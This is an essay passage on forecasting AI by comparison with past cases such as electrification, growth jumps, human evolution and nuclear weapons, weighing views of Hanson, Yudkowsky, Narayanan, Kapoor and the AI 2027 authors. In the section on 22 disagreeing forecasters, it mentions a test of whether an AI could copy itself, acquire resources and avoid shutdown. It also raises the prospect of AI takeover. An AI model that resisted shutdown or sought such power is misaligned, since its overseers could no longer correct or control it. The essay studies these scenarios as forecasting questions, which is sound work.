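Davidson used past technologies to estimate when AGI will arrive, but people more often use them to predict AI's effects. The most influential such comparison is with electricity. It comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They class AI as a general-purpose technology, one that many industries use in many ways, and expect its largest effects to take decades.

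The argument in "AI as Normal Technology" depends on separating the invention of AI methods from the products companies build with them and people's decisions to use those products. Each stage has its own speed limits. The classic example is the switch to electric power in American factories. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the power that drove factory machines. Owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large motor and kept the same layout. The big gains came only in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rebuilt their factories around the flow of work. Better motors would not have sped this up much, because the delay came from buildings, habits and management.

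The evidence mostly fits this account. Forecasters who expected only small effects on national income and employment have been right so far. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel told a historians' meeting in November 2026 that people are taking up generative AI in the most normal way imaginable, in remarks he published as *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*. But early adoption of any technology tends to look normal, so this evidence can't show that the later stages of AI adoption will also resemble electricity's.

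The main objection to comparing AI with electricity is that electricity couldn't rebuild the factories, whereas a sufficiently capable AI might do much of the work of adopting AI. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, disputes the claims that adoption will be slow and that strict speed limits hold back AI progress. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he argues that adoption might not matter much for timing. He expects superhuman AI to appear before firms have finished adopting human-level AI, partly because chess and Go programs went from first beating professionals to beating everyone in only a few years.

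Chess and Go are weak precedents for this because a program can play millions of games against itself and learn immediately who won, while a program that runs a hospital gets slower and less reliable feedback. But Alexander's argument requires only one field, AI research, to resemble chess closely enough, and much of that research consists of writing code and running tests that give quick results.

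### Jumps in the growth of the world economy

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and another of Davidson's reviewers, compares AI with only two past cases, the shifts to farming and to industry. By his estimate, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, about every 900 years under farming, and about every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. He argues that another such jump in growth is possible, and that machine intelligence is the most likely cause because it would let the economy produce workers as quickly as it produces goods.

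In Hanson's record of the past, economic growth became about 280 times faster at the change to farming and 60 times faster at the change to industry. If a third jump falls within that range, the world economy will double every three weeks to three months. This is one of the most extreme forecasts about AI, although people often assume that forecasts based on the past predict little change.

Two jumps are very few to generalise from, and the figures for ancient economies are rough reconstructions. There may not have been separate jumps at all. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that the growth rate of the world's population rose roughly in line with its size from prehistory until the 1960s, which suggests one long, gradual acceleration that then stopped.

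Even if Hanson's two jumps are real, their frequency depends on how a forecaster measures time. Two jumps in 12,000 years gives about a 0.2% chance of another in the next decade. But people now invent far more in a year than they did in an ancient century. Davidson also assumed two transformative events in history but counted by technological progress instead of years, which produced his limit of 1 in 130 a year. That comes to about 7% over a decade, more than 40 times the chance calculated from years.

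### The arrival of human intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the research organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the best precedent for AI is the evolution of human intelligence. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees' brains, and the two species' ancestors separated only six or seven million years ago, a short time for evolution. Yet humans have travelled to the Moon and largely determine where chimpanzees can survive in the wild. Yudkowsky concludes that a fairly small improvement in a mind's design can enormously increase what it can do, and that AI could make a similar gain quickly.

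Hanson replied that the advantage came mostly from culture. People learn from one another and pass on what they know, so each generation starts with more than the last. Our species' history partly supports him. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and started farming only about 12,000 years ago, so for most of that time people with brains like ours had little more power than other large predators. But chimpanzees with another million years would probably not have built up a similar culture, so better brains must have been necessary, even if they were not enough.

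Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also questioned the comparison between AI and human evolution in 2018. Evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to invent things, so they may have been far worse at it than their brains would allow. AI companies constantly work on useful abilities and sell each improvement, so there may be no neglected ability waiting to appear suddenly, as there was when evolution began to favour intelligence.

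People who use this comparison to estimate danger face the reference-class problem again. More than 150 genera of large land animals were alive about 50,000 years ago. About two thirds had disappeared by 10,000 years ago, and human hunting was a major cause in many places. By contrast, fewer than 2% of all mammal species have died out since 1500. Comparing humanity with those large animals therefore suggests much more danger than comparing it with mammals since 1500.

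### Nuclear weapons

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. They reasoned that both technologies could cause global disasters and that only a few organisations could build the most dangerous versions. Others use the nuclear comparison to predict that governments will race to get ahead of their rivals, as the United States did when it feared a German bomb.

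The comparison with nuclear weapons fails most clearly on how the technology spreads. Each new bomb requires more enriched uranium or plutonium. Training the most advanced AI also requires very large numbers of scarce, specialised chips, but anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it at almost no cost. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to invest in defences as well as in limiting access.

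AI also has far more civilian uses than uranium. A government that restricts AI gives up new medicines and cheaper services, so it has more reason to cheat on an agreement. Forecasters can learn something about rivalry between states from nuclear history, but much less about whether controls on AI will hold. In Tetlock's long-range study, the specialists who forecast the spread of nuclear weapons well knew why particular states had stopped pursuing them. Some of those reasons, such as the cost of a weapons programme, don't apply to copying software.

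### Warnings that came to nothing

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that nearly every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, had set off a moral panic. Many serious warnings have also been wrong. In 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, which did not happen. If warnings have nearly always been wrong, a new one deserves little belief. Anyone can check Andreessen's list, so his investments in AI companies don't affect the argument.

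The list has two weaknesses. First, it needs to include warnings that proved right, such as those about asbestos, leaded petrol and damage to the ozone layer, even where governments acted in time to prevent much of the harm. Second, and more seriously, it could never include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to make the list. Any survivors would therefore see a record of no extinctions whether the risk had been tiny or large.

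Even a fair record of 20 false warnings and no true ones would give the next warning a 1 in 22 chance of being right, or about 4.5%, under Laplace's rule. Reducing that to 0.1% would take about 1,000 false warnings as serious as the new one. Few people could list more than a handful of past cases in which specialists thought their own technology might kill everyone.

Some critics dismiss warnings about AI because of their origins. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi trace the current debate to 1990s science fiction and call it a scandal that such ideas still shape it. Origins in fiction are a fair reason to ask for better arguments, but they are not evidence about AI. For example, H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, which the physicist Leo Szilard had read before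 he thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the outside view

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about these comparisons for weeks on the blog Overcoming Bias. They disagreed about how fast AI would advance and whether one project could take over the world. Their underlying disagreement was about method, specifically whether the outside view applies to something new.

Yudkowsky thought the outside view works when the new case comes from the same process as the old ones. A student who has finished every essay the night before the deadline will probably do so again, whatever her plans. Kahneman's textbook committee was another such case. When a new case has different causes from the old ones, he thought, people have to reason from those causes and should make only rough predictions. He also complained that two people who insist on different reference classes have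 no way to settle the argument.

Hanson answered that nobody can reason about causes without general concepts, and that the important question is which concepts to trust. He preferred concepts that had already explained many past cases, such as those economists use to study growth and innovation. Yudkowsky's idea of a mind rapidly improving itself had explained no past case, so Hanson thought forecasters should give it little weight.

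The evidence on forecasting gives Hanson's worry some support, since Tetlock's specialists had trouble beating simple rules despite their explanations. But nearly all of those questions were about elections, wars and economies, where Yudkowsky agrees that the outside view works. The atomic bomb seems to support Yudkowsky, because reasoning from causes was a better guide than the record of earlier bombs. But the physicists' theory also passed Hanson's test, because they had measured in a laboratory how much energy a splitting nucleus releases. Both men could accept a rule that a forecaster may set aside the record of past outcomes when people have tested the relevant mechanism elsewhere, but in 2008 nobody had tested a self-improving AI.

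Events since then partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Several companies are leading the field, close together and spending enormous sums, which is nearer to what Hanson expected than to one small group pulling far ahead. But the systems learned general abilities by a fairly simple method, whereas Hanson had expected progress to depend on slowly combining many specialised tools. Signs that AI now speeds up AI research, such as METR's estimate, are relevant to Yudkowsky's argument but fall far short of the sudden leap he described.

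Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, argued in his 2021 essay *Taboo "Outside View"* that people used "outside view" for too many different practices: counting outcomes in a reference class, extending a trend, averaging several estimates, correcting for a known bias, deferring to experts and dismissing ideas that sound strange. He thought Tetlock's work supported only some of these, and that people used its prestige to justify the rest. He proposed that people stop using the term and name the specific practice instead.

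Averaging estimates, using reference classes and extending numerical trends have each done well in at least one set of scored forecasts. Nobody seems to have tested dismissing strange ideas, and a person who relied on it would have dismissed the possibility of an atomic bomb.

### Twenty-two people who could not agree

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk to find out what divided them. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned specialists recommended by the study's funder and people in the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks in 2023 they read, forecast, and argued online and by video call. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31.

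Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median concerned participant began at 25% and ended at 20%, while the median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics' arguments contributed little to the small fall among the concerned. Three of the six who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI.

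Rosenberg and colleagues think they can rule out some explanations for the disagreement. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main cause. Different views on whether advanced AI will arrive weren't the main cause either, since both groups put about a 90% chance on AI that outperforms people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100. Disagreement about the next few years also explained little. Participants searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds. The best one was whether testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Its answer was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 23-point gap.

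Past cases did more to explain the gap. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which made human extinction within decades seem very unlikely. The concerned group started from cases like Yudkowsky's, in which a more intelligent species arrives and less intelligent ones often die out. The groups disagreed about which past cases AI resembles, not about the historical facts. Both could accept that most decades are uneventful and that mammoths are extinct.

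Concerned participants were also willing to follow several steps of theory to a conclusion, while sceptics doubted that such reasoning predicts anything. Sceptics of this kind will usually prefer a reference class with many members, because it takes less theory to apply. Their doubt may also explain why many sceptics said that a real demonstration of dangerous abilities would make them more concerned. They thought such a demonstration by 2030 was only about 1% likely, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1%.

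Among the concerned group's short-term questions, a war between major powers was one of the events that would most change their estimates. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger accepts a comparison with the Second World War, when governments spent heavily on the atomic bomb.

The two groups' estimates were closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including a halving of the population. Concerned participants gave 40% and sceptics 30%. The median year they expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping events was 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the sceptics. Much of their disagreement was therefore about speed, which is also the main difference between the precedents they started from.

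The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so the study can't show how common either view is. It also can't show that the comparisons caused the forecasts. Some participants may have formed a view of AI first and then picked a past case to justify it, as Khong's critics suspected American officials of doing in 1965.

### AI 2027 against AI as Normal Technology

The teams behind the two best-known accounts of AI's future have tried to find out whose comparison is better. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) doubt that any sensible middle position exists. They argue that the two accounts give different causes for technology's effects, so if their own is wrong, it will probably be entirely wrong.

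They call Kokotajlo's 2021 essay on what 2026 would look like "eerily accurate" about the technology. His predictions about its effects on society were mostly wrong in direction, as he has acknowledged. This is one person's forecast, but Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 failed in the same way.

In July 2025 some members of both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for a strong disagreement about the near future, and were surprised not to find one. That November, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people, and do nearly everything faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would have failed if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within ten years.

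This is an unusually clear condition for giving up a reference class. It also shows that the teams largely agree that electricity is a good comparison for AI that still needs people, but disagree about whether AI will soon stop needing them. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI can't be developed in the laboratory alone, because systems would have to learn from long use in the real world. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect AI progress to speed up sharply once AI automates AI research.

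Some of the shared forecasts can already be checked. Both teams thought AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that now looks likely. On RE-Bench, one of the tests they named, the best score had passed that of human experts by the end of 2025. But both teams also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable "to independently discover new science". If mathematics counts as science, the open problems that AI solved in 2026 proved them wrong more than two years before that date. The teams agreed on little else but made the same mistake, so their agreement was not a sign of accuracy.

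Forecast dates for advanced AI have moved in both directions. In November 2025 Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2030, Eli Lifland's was 2035 and their co-author Thomas Larsen's was 2033, all later than their estimates when they published *AI 2027*. A year later the AI Futures Project expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many other experts also became doubtful about early dates during 2025 and more confident in them in early 2026. These changes came from measurements of AI, not from new knowledge about electricity or the Industrial Revolution.

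Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told an AI conference in July that the normal-technology view holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI with less and less human help. In 2025 he and Kapoor had argued that even self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles lie outside the technology, though they admitted that achieving self-improvement would make it more likely they were wrong.

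That November Kapoor and colleagues announced a new organisation to test such claims. They think AI has improved quickly on tasks whose results are easy to check and much less on open-ended ones. In their first test, AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. That result and METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic could both be correct, since AI may speed up research by writing code and running experiments while people still choose what to study. If so, the teams will learn more by finding out whether AI can take over that choice than by arguing further about the comparison with electricity.

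### Using more than one class

A forecaster who can't choose among classes can give each one a weight. Davidson gave 30% to each of his three ways of counting tries and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He says he set these weights by intuition. Applying them to his estimates of 4%, 8% and 15% gives 8.1%, about the same as his final answer.

The weights can then change as evidence arrives. Suppose someone gives equal weight to Laplace's rule and to Davidson's rule with a first-year chance of 1 in 300. Laplace's rule gave about a 1.4% chance that AI research would fail for 70 years, while Davidson's gave about 81%. After those failures, the weight on Laplace's rule should fall from 50% to under 2%. Evidence can therefore discredit a class that implied success would come much too early.

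Seventy years of failure is weak evidence for choosing between classes that all allowed for a long wait. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 gave that much failure a probability of 81%, and a chance of 1 in 1,000 gave it 93%. Someone who began with equal weight on the two would now have 46% on 1 in 300 and 54% on 1 in 1,000, although 1 in 300 gives a nearly three times higher chance of success in the next ten years.

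The method of averaging also matters, especially when the estimates are far apart. In the study of 22 people, the two groups' final estimates of catastrophe were 20% and 0.12%, which have a plain average of about 10%. Many forecasting researchers prefer to average the odds geometrically, by multiplying the two sets of odds and taking the square root, which gives 1.7%. The difference matters a great deal to a government deciding how much to spend on safety, but neither group's account of history can settle which average is right.

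The alternative is to ask what caused the outcome in each past case and whether that cause is present in AI. A past case may be a good guide to one question and useless for another, as with margarine and cultivated meat.

| Question about AI | Past case | Shared cause | Where the comparison could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon will firms reorganise around it? | Electric motors in factories | Managers have to redesign the work and staff have to learn it | AI systems might do the redesigning |
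| Will governments race to get ahead? | The atomic bomb | Each fears that a rival will gain a military advantage | Private companies lead and sell to many countries |
| Can governments stop it spreading? | Enriched uranium | Only a few suppliers make an essential input | A trained model is cheap to copy |
| Could it displace people? | Early humans and large mammals | One side can plan and invent better | People design AI, and mammoths had no influence over human brains |

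Knowing the mechanism also shows which past numbers are worth collecting. Suppose someone wants to know how far a car maker's share price might move in a year, but can't decide whether to compare it with other car makers or with software firms. If she knows that share prices move in largely unpredictable steps, she can look up how large the steps have been for each group, and the choice of group matters less. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks the pace of AI adoption depends on how quickly firms reorganise could look up how long reorganisation took with electric motors, computers and the internet, regardless of how closely those technologies resemble AI.

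This approach has some support. The nuclear specialists did better than generalists only where the mechanism was well understood, which excluded questions such as changing borders. By contrast, when Goodwin and colleagues matched new electronics with old ones by product features, similarity barely improved the forecasts. But nobody has run a test in which some forecasters compare mechanisms, others weight several classes of past cases, and both are scored on new technologies.

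Comparing mechanisms, unlike counting, also lets people dismiss any unwelcome precedent by finding a difference in its causes, just as project planners insist that their own project is unique. One safeguard is to write down, before looking at the outcomes, which differences would matter and in which direction. Narayanan and Kapoor partly did this when they said that the development and deployment of strong AGI within ten years would refute their view. People who favor other comparisons could be asked to name an equally definite condition.
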